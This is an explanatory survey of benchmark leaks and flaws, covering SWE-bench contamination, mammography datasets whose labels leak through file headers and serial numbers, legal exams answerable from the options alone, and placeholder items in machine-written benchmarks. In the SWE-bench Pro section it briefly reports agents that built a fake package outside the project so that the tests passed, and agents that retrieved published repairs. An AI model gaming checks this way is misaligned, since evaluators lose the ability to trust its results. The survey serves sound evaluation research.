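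Yang and colleagues tested whether the 31.7% of SWE-bench issues that name a changed file indicate a defect in the benchmark. They matched each issue with another from the same project that SWE-bench doesn't include. The paired repairs were similar in size and at most a year apart. Among these control issues, 57 of 199 (28.6%) named a changed file, a difference of six issues that could easily be chance. People who report bugs often say which file is involved, and an agent working in a real project would get the same help. Without the control, a benchmark maker might have deleted the file names and made the items less realistic.

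File names in the issues also complicate a popular test of memory. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of an issue, but not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model was right up to 76% of the time on Verified, and models did worse on projects outside the benchmark. The researchers took this as a sign that models remembered the items. But a model doesn't need to remember the file when the issue names it, and OpenAI's reviewers had selected the Verified issues for clarity.

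Yang and colleagues repeated the test after dropping every pair in which either issue named a changed file, which left 100 pairs. They gave each model three guesses. GPT-4.1 found the file in 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no memorisation to a considerable amount. The control issues are also public, so a model may have seen both groups in training, which would make the difference smaller.

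### Repairing, finding and remembering

A SWE-bench score counts every patch that passes the tests, whether the agent worked out the repair from the issue and the code, found the published repair while working, or recalled it from training. Removing the later repository history and blocking network access stops the agent from finding the published repair, but not from recalling it. Opus 4.8 Max's 73.0% may therefore still include some recalled repairs.

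In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models remembered. In a first experiment, they revealed each Verified issue to a model a little at a time, without the code, and experts judged whether its answers included details it had not been told. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of items, and could recall lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure is open to the same doubt as Liang and colleagues' result, because an experienced programmer can also guess a likely file name from half an issue, and the experiment did not include issues the models had never seen for comparison.

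Their main experiment did have one. They disguised the code without changing what it does. Software between the agent and the project consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's "QuerySet" might appear as "LedgerSuite", and translated the agent's commands back to the original names. They also reworded the issue, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug in a different style. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on Verified, and the new names caused the largest drop.

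To test whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues also disguised newer tasks, which programmers had created after the models' release. The agents needed more steps, but their scores held up. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, and this result is better evidence of memory than the recall experiment. But it doesn't show that the models had memorised particular repairs. A model that has learned Django's layout well, as many human programmers have, would also lose time when every name changed. Some of the 6 to 14 points may therefore reflect knowledge that would help with a new Django bug.

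These measurements can't be used to divide one score into three parts. Chen and colleagues tested smaller or older models than Jain did, on a different benchmark, and an agent that has memorized a repair may still look it up.

### Where the two benchmarks stand

SWE-bench Verified is still in use, with repairs. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 items, removes all repository history from after each issue, and gives the agent no network access.

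OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly by the same kinds of fault as in Verified. That estimate also casts doubt on the 87.1% that Opus 4.8 Max scored with open access. The model failed only 12.9% of the tasks, so it must have passed more than half of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, but OpenAI's reviewers put that fault at no more than 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model must have met requirements that the task did not state properly, which is much easier for an agent that has seen the published repair.

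Two groups have since repaired the public tasks. Pujun Zheng and seven co-workers released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks the sites that host the code and refines 102 tasks. With the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

Dan and colleagues followed in October with their own version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When they rewrote the instructions for a task flagged by an audit, an engineer who had not seen the original instructions or the gold patch had to solve it from the new text alone. They also removed the later repository history, and during a run the agent can connect only to the model that drives it. On every task, an empty patch fails and the gold patch passes.

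With the network closed, some agents built a fake copy of a software package they could not download. They put it outside the project's own files, and the tests accepted it. Dan and colleagues now run the tests in a fresh environment that includes the agent's changes to the project but not the fake package. *Arctic-SWE*, also from October, reports that the original SWE-bench Pro environments still contain the repair in their later history, so anyone who uses them has to remove that history first.

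The best system on V2, Anthropic's Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 solves 87.2%. Little of the 99.4% can come from looking up the answer. When Dan and colleagues opened the network as a test, Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 runs, far less often than Opus 4.8 Max had in Cursor's test. Memorization is harder to rule out, because the repairs are public and older than the models. V2 also removed the faulty tasks that required systems to guess names missing from the instructions, and passing one of those tasks could reveal that a system had memorized the repair.

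## Mammography datasets: labels predicted by file headers and serial numbers

Medical image datasets can leak answers less visibly than SWE-bench, where agents could find an answer written out in the repository history. Suppose a hospital exports its cancer scans with one program and its healthy scans with another, and the two programs save images of different sizes. Anyone who knows the sizes can tell the groups apart without looking at the images.

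Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, looked for label leakage in six public mammography datasets that researchers use to train and score models. All three work at Qanary, which develops mammography software, and they found the first case while preparing to compare quantum and classical machine learning. Two of them have applied for a patent on checking input data, so they have an interest in showing that such checks are needed. However, the team published its code and results, including results for datasets that passed.

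### A classifier that never sees the breast

The test trains a classifier on information that should be unrelated to disease. The geometry control uses only an image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio, which come from the file header (the technical information stored with the image). The texture control uses four overall statistics of sharpness and contrast, computed after resizing every image to the same dimensions.

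Toufah and colleagues score each control by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier gives every scan a number, and the AUC is the chance that a random malignant scan gets a higher number than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Accuracy would be misleading because if 70% of the cases are malignant, a classifier that calls everything malignant is right 70% of the time, even though its AUC is 0.5. If a control's AUC is above 0.60, Toufah and colleagues investigate the dataset before training anything on it.

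KAU-BCMD, a dataset from King Abdulaziz University, far exceeded the limit. Its labels are radiologists' ratings, and the test compared scans rated normal with scans rated suspicious. In the team's own copy, the 1,865 normal images came in three sizes and the 126 suspicious ones in 26 other sizes, so the geometry control scored 1.0000. On a public copy it averaged 0.979, slightly lower because four images of one patient had an unusual width close to that of some normal scans. Separate export or cropping procedures would produce this pattern, but the team did not see how the files were made. The team expected that every model in its planned comparison, quantum or classical, would have scored close to 1.

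Developers usually resize images before training, which removes the difference in dimensions. But the texture control still scored 0.847 on the resized public copy. Resizing can't restore detail that one group of images has lost, and it may not remove traces of how the files were compressed.

### The two halves of CMMD

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) has a different problem, which is the uneven mix of cases in its two parts. *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the database was assembled from two hospitals that used scanners from two manufacturers. The first part, D1, has both benign and malignant cases, while D2 was meant for research on the molecular subtypes of breast cancer, so nearly everyone in it has cancer. The paper's technical validation section is one sentence, which leaves quality assurance to the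 institution that collected the data.

All CMMD images have the same dimensions, so the geometry control could only score 0.5000. The texture control scored 0.6275, which led Toufah and colleagues to look more closely. Every patient identifier begins with D1 or D2. The label file lists 563 of the 1,107 breasts in the D1 group as malignant (51%), compared with 753 of the 765 in the D2 group (98%).

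The AUC of the prefix alone can be calculated from these counts by considering random pairs of one malignant and one benign breast. In about 56% of pairs, the malignant breast is from D2 and the benign one is from D1, so the prefix ranks them correctly. In 43%, both come from the same part, which is a tie and counts as half. The prefix is wrong in the remaining 1%. The AUC is therefore 0.56 plus half of 0.43, or about 0.775.

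### Serial numbers in D1

Toufah and colleagues responded by dropping D2. D1 alone is almost evenly balanced, and it passed both controls they had specified in advance, with scores of 0.5000 for geometry and 0.5810 for texture. They used it as their corrected dataset until they tried one more control, in which they gave the classifier only the four digits from each D1 identifier (0001 from D1-0001, for example). The classifier scored 0.9926 on the 331 test breasts.

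The reason is visible when the breasts are sorted by serial number and divided into tenths:

| Tenth of the serial numbers | Malignant fraction |
|---|---|
| 1st (lowest) | 0.54 |
| 2nd | 0.36 |
| 3rd | 0.89 |
| 4th | 0.43 |
| 5th | 0.00 |
| 6th | 0.00 |
| 7th | 0.00 |
| 8th | 0.88 |
| 9th | 1.00 |
| 10th (highest) | 0.98 |

Knowing only which tenth of the serial-number list a breast falls in would give an AUC of about 0.94. The classifier does better because the mixed tenths also contain long runs of a single diagnosis. Checking only whether cancer is more common at higher serial numbers would give about 0.64, because the fraction of cancers falls and then rises again along the list. The control works because its classifier, built from decision trees, can pick out separate ranges of serial numbers.

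These identifiers would pass a structural check because they are in the right format. Identifiers have leaked diagnoses before. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) point out in *Medical Data Mining* that when a dataset's makers replace real patient identifiers to protect privacy, the computer-generated replacements can carry information about when and where a record was made. It isn't known whether that happened in CMMD or whether someone numbered the patients in batches by diagnosis.

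### What a model can learn from the pixels

Toufah and colleagues note that a model that receives only pixels cannot read a serial number. The 0.9926 therefore doesn't show that any published CMMD result is inflated. The serial number could help a model in two ways. First, the model might receive the identifier along with the image, perhaps in a file name. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists file names, paths and alternative text among the possible leaks and recommends removing them.

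The second is that scans with nearby serial numbers look alike for reasons unrelated to disease, such as dating from the same period. Toufah and colleagues did not test for this in D1, but Perlich, Melville and colleagues, who won a 2008 competition, did so on other mammography data. In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), they noted that 36% of the 254 patients with identifiers below 20,000 had cancer, compared with less than 2% of the other 1,458. The organisers later explained that they had combined cases from different periods to get more cancers.

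Perlich and her co-workers used the identifiers to win, then tested whether deleting them would have removed the leak. Using only non-cancerous spots on the scans, they tried to predict the patient's identifier group from 117 image measurements. The AUC was 0.865 for one group and 0.75 for another. The measurements contained information about where a scan came from, and the team concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from this without knowing it.

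Standard processing does not reliably remove such traces. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could tell almost perfectly which of three mammography datasets, including CMMD, an exam came from, even after identical processing. Differences within D1 may well be smaller than those between datasets.

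Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a widely used brain tumour benchmark of MRI scans in which the tumour-free images came from a different source than most of the others. A classifier that used only header information, such as file size and compression settings, reached 0.959 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. ResNet-50, a standard image model, reached 0.967, and the best of nine models reached 0.989. The image models never saw the headers, so they must have used something in the pixels, but the scores don't show whether that was the tumour, traces of the source, or both.

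A header classifier should also be scored on the benchmark's own test set. On a chest X-ray dataset that Vangala and colleagues used as a comparison, the header classifier scored 0.992 within the training data but 0.496 on the official test images, so the shortcut in the training data did not help on the test.

### How much a pass means

Toufah and colleagues ran different controls on different datasets, partly because the available information differed. In this table of AUCs, a dash means they report no separate result for that control.

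| Dataset | Geometry | Texture | Collection prefix | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | 0.979 | 0.847 | – | – |
| CMMD, both parts | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.775 | – |
| CMMD, D1 only | 0.500 | 0.581 | – | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.654 | – | – | 0.540 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | 0.573 | – | – | – |
| INbreast | 0.486 | – | – | – |
| M-SYNTH, simulated scans | – | 0.507 | – | – |

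The failure of CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms, is the least certain. Its score of 0.654 is an average over 20 random splits of the patients, and Toufah and colleagues decided to judge by that average after seeing the results. On the official test sets for the dataset's two types of abnormality, the geometry control scored 0.563 and 0.588, both below the limit, although the first score comes from only 37 images. Image size may also contain real medical information, because the films are cropped to the breast and larger breasts may give larger images.

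The passes are uncertain too. With a limit of 0.55 instead of 0.60, both D1 and VinDr-Mammo would have failed. D1 also passed every control on the original list even though its serial numbers revealed nearly every diagnosis, so Toufah and colleagues conclude that a pass does not guarantee that a dataset is free of leaks. A pass means only that one simple classifier found no leak in the fields tested, which for INbreast and VinDr-Mammo meant image size alone. The controls are still worth running, since reading the headers takes minutes and a clear failure can save months of work on a useless comparison.

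### How much leaks change a score

A leak's effect on a score can be out of proportion to its severity. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects of several kinds of leak on 2,047 ordinary tabular datasets. For each dataset, he compared a correct evaluation with one that had a deliberately added leak, and recorded the change in AUC.

Using the test data when rescaling or otherwise preparing the inputs, the mistake textbooks warn about most, had almost no effect. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 to the score on average and raised it in 92% of datasets. On datasets of typical size (about 1,900 rows), Roth attributes roughly 90% of that gain to luck. Copying test cases into the training data at a rate of 10% added 0.013 to 0.026, and higher rates could add more than 0.07 for models that memorise easily. Ignoring the chronological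 order of events added 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with real timestamps.

These averages may not carry over to images. In the brain tumour benchmark, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training set, yet when Vangala and colleagues removed them, balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average. Removing them would leave the link between source and diagnosis intact, but a benchmark maker might conclude from this result that the data were now clean.

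Roth's experiments also leave out the kind of leak found in CMMD, because most public tabular datasets have had their identifier columns removed. Toufah and colleagues did not measure how much a trained model's score would fall without the leaks, so the mammography datasets have no comparable figure.

### Changing the evidence

A metadata classifier can find a leak only in fields that someone gives it. Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether the answers change. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, combines the two for benchmarks in which a model must answer from a supplied text. He calculates

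metadata ratio = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

evidence effect = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

He shuffles the evidence by pairing each question and its answer key with the text from another item. If the answers depend on the text, accuracy should fall.

Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to show that the two measures can disagree. Its metadata ratio was a moderate 0.643, and the metadata predicted the labels barely better than always guessing the most common one, so a search for metadata shortcuts would have found little wrong. But the evidence effect was zero, so the system's accuracy had to come from something other than the passages, such as the wording of the questions. This proves that such a benchmark is possible, though Shao found no existing one that behaved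 this way.

Shao's results on real data show that the shuffle test can easily mislead. In SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling made no difference to a simple classifier based on word frequencies, but it lowered the language model BERT's score by 37 percentage points. The evidence mattered, but the simple classifier was too weak to use it. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, the stronger models' scores fell by 63 to 68 points. When Shao reconstructed a benchmark from real HotpotQA questions, even the stronger models' scores barely fell, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label. A model could score 96% by always giving that label, so the test reveals little about the passages.

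The evidence may also be too weak to help predict the answer. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict whether drug programmes would advance beyond Phase II trials, using a file of mostly genetic evidence on each of 286 gene-disease pairs. Its accuracy was 78.3%, but fell to 53.1% when they hid the names and left the numbers unchanged. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about the same. When they restored the names and deleted the evidence, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The model may have remembered how the programmes turned out. When asked directly for the recorded outcome, it answered in 238 cases and was right in 83.6% of them.

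Deleting the file also changed the length and format of the prompt, and a simple classifier trained on the genetic data did no better than guessing, so the data held little for the model to use. Brilli and Georgila therefore added a line to the prompt that pointed to the right answer 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. Without a check like this, an evidence-change test that finds no effect can't show whether the model ignores the evidence or the evidence doesn't contain the answer.

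## Legal multiple-choice tests: answerable without the question

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier correctly guessed 67% of the labels in SNLI from only one sentence of each pair. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34%.

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar blind test. The tester shows the model only the answer options, without the question, and asks which is most likely correct. Like the mammography controls that were not shown the breast, the model should do no better than chance, which is 25% with four options, but many models do. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that in 11 of 12 cases, models given only the options beat the score for always choosing the most common answer.

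### What four options can reveal

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the blind test on a professional exam. In July 2024 the Ukrainian commission that vets judges published all the questions and official answers it uses to test candidates for the appeal courts. Ovcharov turned them into UA-JudgeExam, a benchmark of 11,990 four-option items.

One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The options are to exercise property rights in protected intellectual property, to dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, or to perform various everyday transactions. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from Ukraine's Civil Code. The last option differs from that phrase by one word and isn't legal language. The first option also distorts the code, which gives children personal rights over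 their creations but not property rights. Someone who knows the code can therefore recognise the genuine phrase without knowing that the question is about children.

Given the options of every item in eight random orders, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the key 38.3% of the time. Always answering A scores only 28.9%, because the key is slightly more common there, and choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. Those words appeared for exactly one option in only 19.6% of items, and that option was the key about two thirds of the time, which gives an overall score of 12.8%. The model must therefore have used something subtler than exact quotation. Ovcharov attributes its score to the key often sounding more like real law than the wrong options (distractors) do.

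### The gate of eight orders

The obvious repair is to delete the items that a model can answer blind. Ovcharov's gate rejected an item if Haiku picked the key in five or more of the eight orders. One correct answer would be weak evidence, because it could be a guess. If the model has probability p of picking the key each time, and the eight answers are independent, the chance of exactly k hits is

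P(k) = C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eight orders. For a clean item, p is 0.25. Five hits then have a probability of 2.31%, six 0.38%, and seven or eight about 0.04% together, so the gate wrongly rejects 2.7% of clean items.

The gate is much less reliable at catching a moderate leak. It rejects an item that the model answers correctly half the time in only 36% of cases. Lowering the threshold to four hits would catch more of these items but delete more clean ones, while testing 24 times (the number of possible orders) would improve detection at three times the cost:

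| Chance of picking the key each time | Rejected at 5 or more hits in 8 | Rejected at 4 or more hits in 8 | Rejected at 11 or more hits in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (clean item) | 2.7% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 36% | 64% | 73% |
| 75% | 89% | 97% | 99.9% |

Haiku's actual answers to an item were not independent across the eight option orders. It chose the correct answer in all eight orders for 1,419 items, when chance would predict 0.2 items, and in none of them for 3,517 items (29.3%), when chance would predict 10%. Shuffling the options often left its preference unchanged. The gate catches all 1,419 items that Haiku answered correctly in every order, and its weakness matters for items where the model's choice varies with the order.

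### Why cleared items stay open to other models

The gate kept 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the questions. Ovcharov then gave the same items, again without the questions, to 18 models that had not been used to select them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right.

A model can also beat 25% without reading the options if it favours a position where the key is common. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items, and the key was at A in 29% of them, so this habit alone would have earned it 28.7%. Ovcharov calculated the same figure for each model and subtracted it from the blind score:

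| Model | Blind score | Expected from position habit | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 (used for the gate) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

None of the other 13 models had an excess above 3.1 points.

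A second check doesn't require an estimate of the model's position habit. On 400 items, Ovcharov put the key in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key at A is the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for the other positions. Those rates add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must average 25%, however strongly the model favors some positions. Sonnet 4.6 chose the key 12% of the time in the first position and 65% in the last, but its average across all four was 36%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50%. Both averages are higher than position habit alone would produce.

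The gate fails to transfer to other models because it keeps items on which Haiku, without the question, either picks a wrong answer or guesses. Haiku's below-chance score suggests that it often picked a distractor instead of guessing, and a model with more legal knowledge may not pick the same one. GPT-5.6 matched Haiku's blind choice on 35% of items, compared with 42% to 53% for ten of the other models. The gate did find real leaks. Without the question, 11 of the 12 models that Ovcharov tested on a sample of rejected items scored between 52% and 79%. But the gate couldn't detect leaks that require more knowledge than Haiku has.

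GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the cleared items when it was shown the question. The blind result means that a score of about 50% on the cleared exam is no evidence that a model can use the questions, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 ignored the question when it had one.

Ovcharov tested only one gating model on one exam, so other gates may work better. He recommends using several models from different companies, but this would remove more clean items. If five models guessed independently and any one of them could reject an item, the gate would delete about 13% of clean items instead of 2.7%. It would also miss items that only a later model, with more legal knowledge than all five, could answer without the question.

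### Options that only point to the question

Some legal exams don't have this problem. *LEXam* (2025) draws 2,045 multiple-choice questions from law exams at the University of Zurich. Ovcharov ran the blind test on the 1,655 that have four options, using GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% when the questions were included.

In all of these items, the question lists numbered statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i und iii", so the options alone contain no legal content for a model to judge. The difference between the two exams supports Ovcharov's view that the leak comes from the format and not from law as a subject, though two benchmarks are little evidence for a general rule. Benchmark makers who can write items this way can avoid the leak without filtering.

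### BenchMarker's audit of 12 benchmarks

The blind test finds one of several faults that affect multiple-choice items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for three. It searches the web for copies of each item, which a model may have memorised. To detect shortcuts, it has three models answer from the options alone and guess the hidden question. If they answer correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question, the tool reports a shortcut. It also checks each item against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as having a single best answer and avoiding vague terms.

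BenchMarker's judgements come from language models, so the team checked them against 8,042 human judgements, about half of them from earlier research on student exams. The best model agreed with people on 82% of shortcut labels (0.61 after correcting for chance), and the best search method agreed on 71% of labels for online copies (0.44). For writing errors, chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 on AI benchmarks but only 0.33 on student exams. The model was 86% accurate on those exams, but would have been 93% accurate if it had never reported an error. BenchMarker is therefore better suited to comparing whole benchmarks than to deciding whether a particular question is flawed.

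The team ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The tool found online copies of 47% of the sampled items in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. That figure is more likely too low than too high, because in the comparison with people the tool was right in 86% of the cases it reported but missed many others.

Every sampled item in HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a passage, broke at least two of the writing rules, and the average item broke about eight. This is partly because the rules were written for student exams, and one of them forbids asking for the end of an unfinished sentence, which is close to HellaSwag's intended task. But the writing errors seem to affect results. When the team removed all items with two or more errors from the 12 benchmarks, some of the ten models compared moved by up to two places in the ranking,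 more than randomly deleting the same number of items would explain. Removing items with online copies or shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

### Repairs that add other flaws

Balepur, Rajasekaran and their co-workers also ran BenchMarker on benchmarks that other researchers had already repaired. GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro, which makes MMLU harder by adding distractors written by language models, raised the share of items with implausible distractors from 7% to 17% and the share with a second correct answer from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the key is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change", so even a model that gets the physics right has to guess between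 them.

Asking a model to fix the errors only partly works. Three models rewrote TruthfulQA items after receiving a list of each item's flaws. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

Ovcharov had similar trouble when he tried to make distractors more convincing by replacing them with correct answers to other questions in the exam, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's blind score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Avoiding the model's choice and guessing among the other three options would succeed only 27.7% of the time, so Ovcharov overstates the problem when he calls the new set just as exploitable. But a score so far below chance shows that the options still contain a clue, which another model might learn to use correctly.

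Gururangan and his co-workers had warned about this in 2018. In SNLI, a sentence containing the word "no" often contradicts its partner. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in sentences with the other two labels, and a classifier could then use it to rule out contradiction.

Making the distractors harder isn't a reliable solution either, according to *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which compares 27 models' results on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. A benchmark maker can remove the options and ask for a written answer, but then the scorer has to recognise correct answers in many wordings.

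### Shortcut, inference or memory

A model that picks the correct answer without seeing the question may still be using knowledge the test covers. Students who only half know a subject also eliminate false options and guess what the examiner had in mind. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined how models choose answers without the question by classifying 180 of their written chains of reasoning on ARC, a set of school science questions.

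Some of the models' strategies were superficial. Shown only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, because the hidden question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

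More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the large difference suggests that guessing the question helped.

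BenchMarker's shortcut test uses this distinction. Models could pick the correct answer without seeing the question for 83% of the TruthfulQA items, but BenchMarker reports shortcuts in only 6%, because in most cases the models also worked out the question. Memorisation could produce the same pattern. Nearly half of the TruthfulQA items are online, and a model that saw an item in training might recall the question when it sees the options. By excluding every item whose question the model can reconstruct, the test may therefore count memorised items as inferred ones, so its result should be read alongside BenchMarker's separate result for online copies.

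Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue that models can answer without the question mainly because they have memorised test items. They gave 17 open models only the options from six benchmarks, and one model scored 74.9% on HellaSwag. They then trained a model on test items from 15 subjects of a Chinese benchmark. Its score without the questions rose from 33% to 63% on those subjects, but only from 32% to 34% on 15 others. This shows that memorised items can produce high scores without the questions, and that the model hadn't just learned a general trick. The experiment doesn't establish that memory produced the high scores of models already in use, whose training data Cao and colleagues couldn't inspect.

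Ovcharov tested for memorization more directly by showing models an item with one distractor missing and asking them to supply it word for word. An examiner's invented wrong answer can't be worked out from the law, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may well have seen some of the exam. But neither did better in the blind test on the items it could reproduce. For Gemini, the difference was −3 points, with an interval from −20 to +14, so a moderate effect of memorization is still possible. Ovcharov did not report this test for GPT-5.6, the model with the highest blind score.

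If memory isn't the explanation, the models are probably recognising correct statements of law. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is meant to show. Recognising a genuine phrase from the Civil Code is reasonable evidence that a model knows the code, but not that it can read a legal question and apply the right rule. Ovcharov has no comparison results from Ukrainian lawyers who saw only the options, and they might also score well above 25%.

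## Machine-written benchmarks: items that fit the template and test nothing

People wrote the Ukrainian exam questions to test candidates' knowledge of law. Models and scripts can now write a whole benchmark from a description of what it should measure. This saves a lot of work, but it can produce placeholder items, which fit the format but don't test the stated ability.

### How a script or a model writes items

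*FactoryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark about industrial robots. A script generated its 69,691 items from 21 hand-written templates. For each item, the script picks a stretch of sensor data from one of about 15,000 recordings and fills the template's slots with details such as the type of fault and the time it occurred. The recordings are already labelled, so the script can also compute the correct answer. For a multiple-choice item, it draws four statements from a pool, checks each against the labels, and makes sure exactly one is true.

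Each of these steps can go wrong without breaking the format. An unfilled slot may leave the words "SIGNAL NAME" in the question, and a schema check will accept them because they are text. If the stretch of data ends before the fault begins, the question is about something the data don't show, so FactoryBench has rules for where the stretch must fall. The wording may also give away the answer. To find such templates, FactoryBench replaces the sensor data with noise and checks whether models can still answer.

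Near-duplicates are harder to avoid. Each FactoryBench template produces about 3,300 items on average. The details vary, but a model that is good at one template will probably do well on most of its items. The responses are therefore not independent, so the 3,300 items reveal much less about the model than 3,300 separate questions would. The team also released a smaller set of 3,000 items, balanced across the templates.

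*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has models write the items. The software first summarises an existing benchmark in a "domain card", which lists its topics and typical terms. A designer model receives the card, a schema with 17 fields, and quotas for each topic, difficulty level and question type. If the designer falls short of a quota, the software asks for more items. The designer therefore has to supply a set number of hard questions whether or not they are good, and it assigns the difficulty labels itself.

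### A complete item that tests nothing

Here are the main fields of an invented item that follows the BenchBench schema:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Topic | Computer networks |
| Subtopic | Transport protocols |
| Question type | Single choice |
| Declared difficulty | L4, the second-hardest level |
| Question | An engineer must choose a transport protocol for a new application. After weighing the trade-offs, what should the engineer do? |
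| Option A | Choose a protocol at random |
| Option B | Choose the protocol that best fits the application's requirements |
| Option C | Ignore the application's requirements |
| Option D | Avoid sending any data |
| Answer | B |
| Explanation | The protocol should match the application's requirements. |

The item has four options, the key is a single letter, and the explanation is within the length limits, so it passes a schema check. But answering it requires no knowledge of transport protocols. The answer is still B if you replace "transport protocol" with "database". Almost every model will get it right, so the item can't distinguish models by their knowledge of networks.

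The item might also pass BenchBench's later checks. After the schema check, a panel of at least ten models answers every item, and a judging model can label an item as clean, ambiguous, not well posed, or wrongly keyed. This question is clear and its key is correct, so "clean" would be a reasonable label. The designer's instructions ask for plausible wrong options, but the judge has no label for an item that lacks them. The panel's answers would show that every model got the item right, but Zheng and his co-workers use such statistics mainly to compare designers.

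### What BenchBench rejected

The designers wrote 16,669 items on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The checks removed 1,776 of them (10.7%). An item could fail because it broke the format, could not be scored, was ambiguous or badly posed, or had a wrong key. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many failed for each reason, but their counts do show which kinds of item failed most:

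| Kind of item | Written | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 10,324 | 9,708 | 6% |
| Several correct options | 1,397 | 1,121 | 20% |
| Open-ended | 3,366 | 2,869 | 15% |
| Structured answer | 1,439 | 1,094 | 24% |
| Easiest level (L1) | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4% |
| Hardest level (L5) | 1,554 | 1,244 | 20% |

Some of the items designers labelled hardest were probably hard only because they were faulty. The judging model may also have rejected some sound items that it could not solve.

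Two people then checked a sample of 146 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%). They agreed on 97.3% of the sample, which implies that both flagged only one of the five. They also rated each item's clarity, answer key, solvability and format, but not whether it tested its topic. The transport protocol question could therefore have received full marks, and the 3.4% does not estimate how many placeholder items there are.

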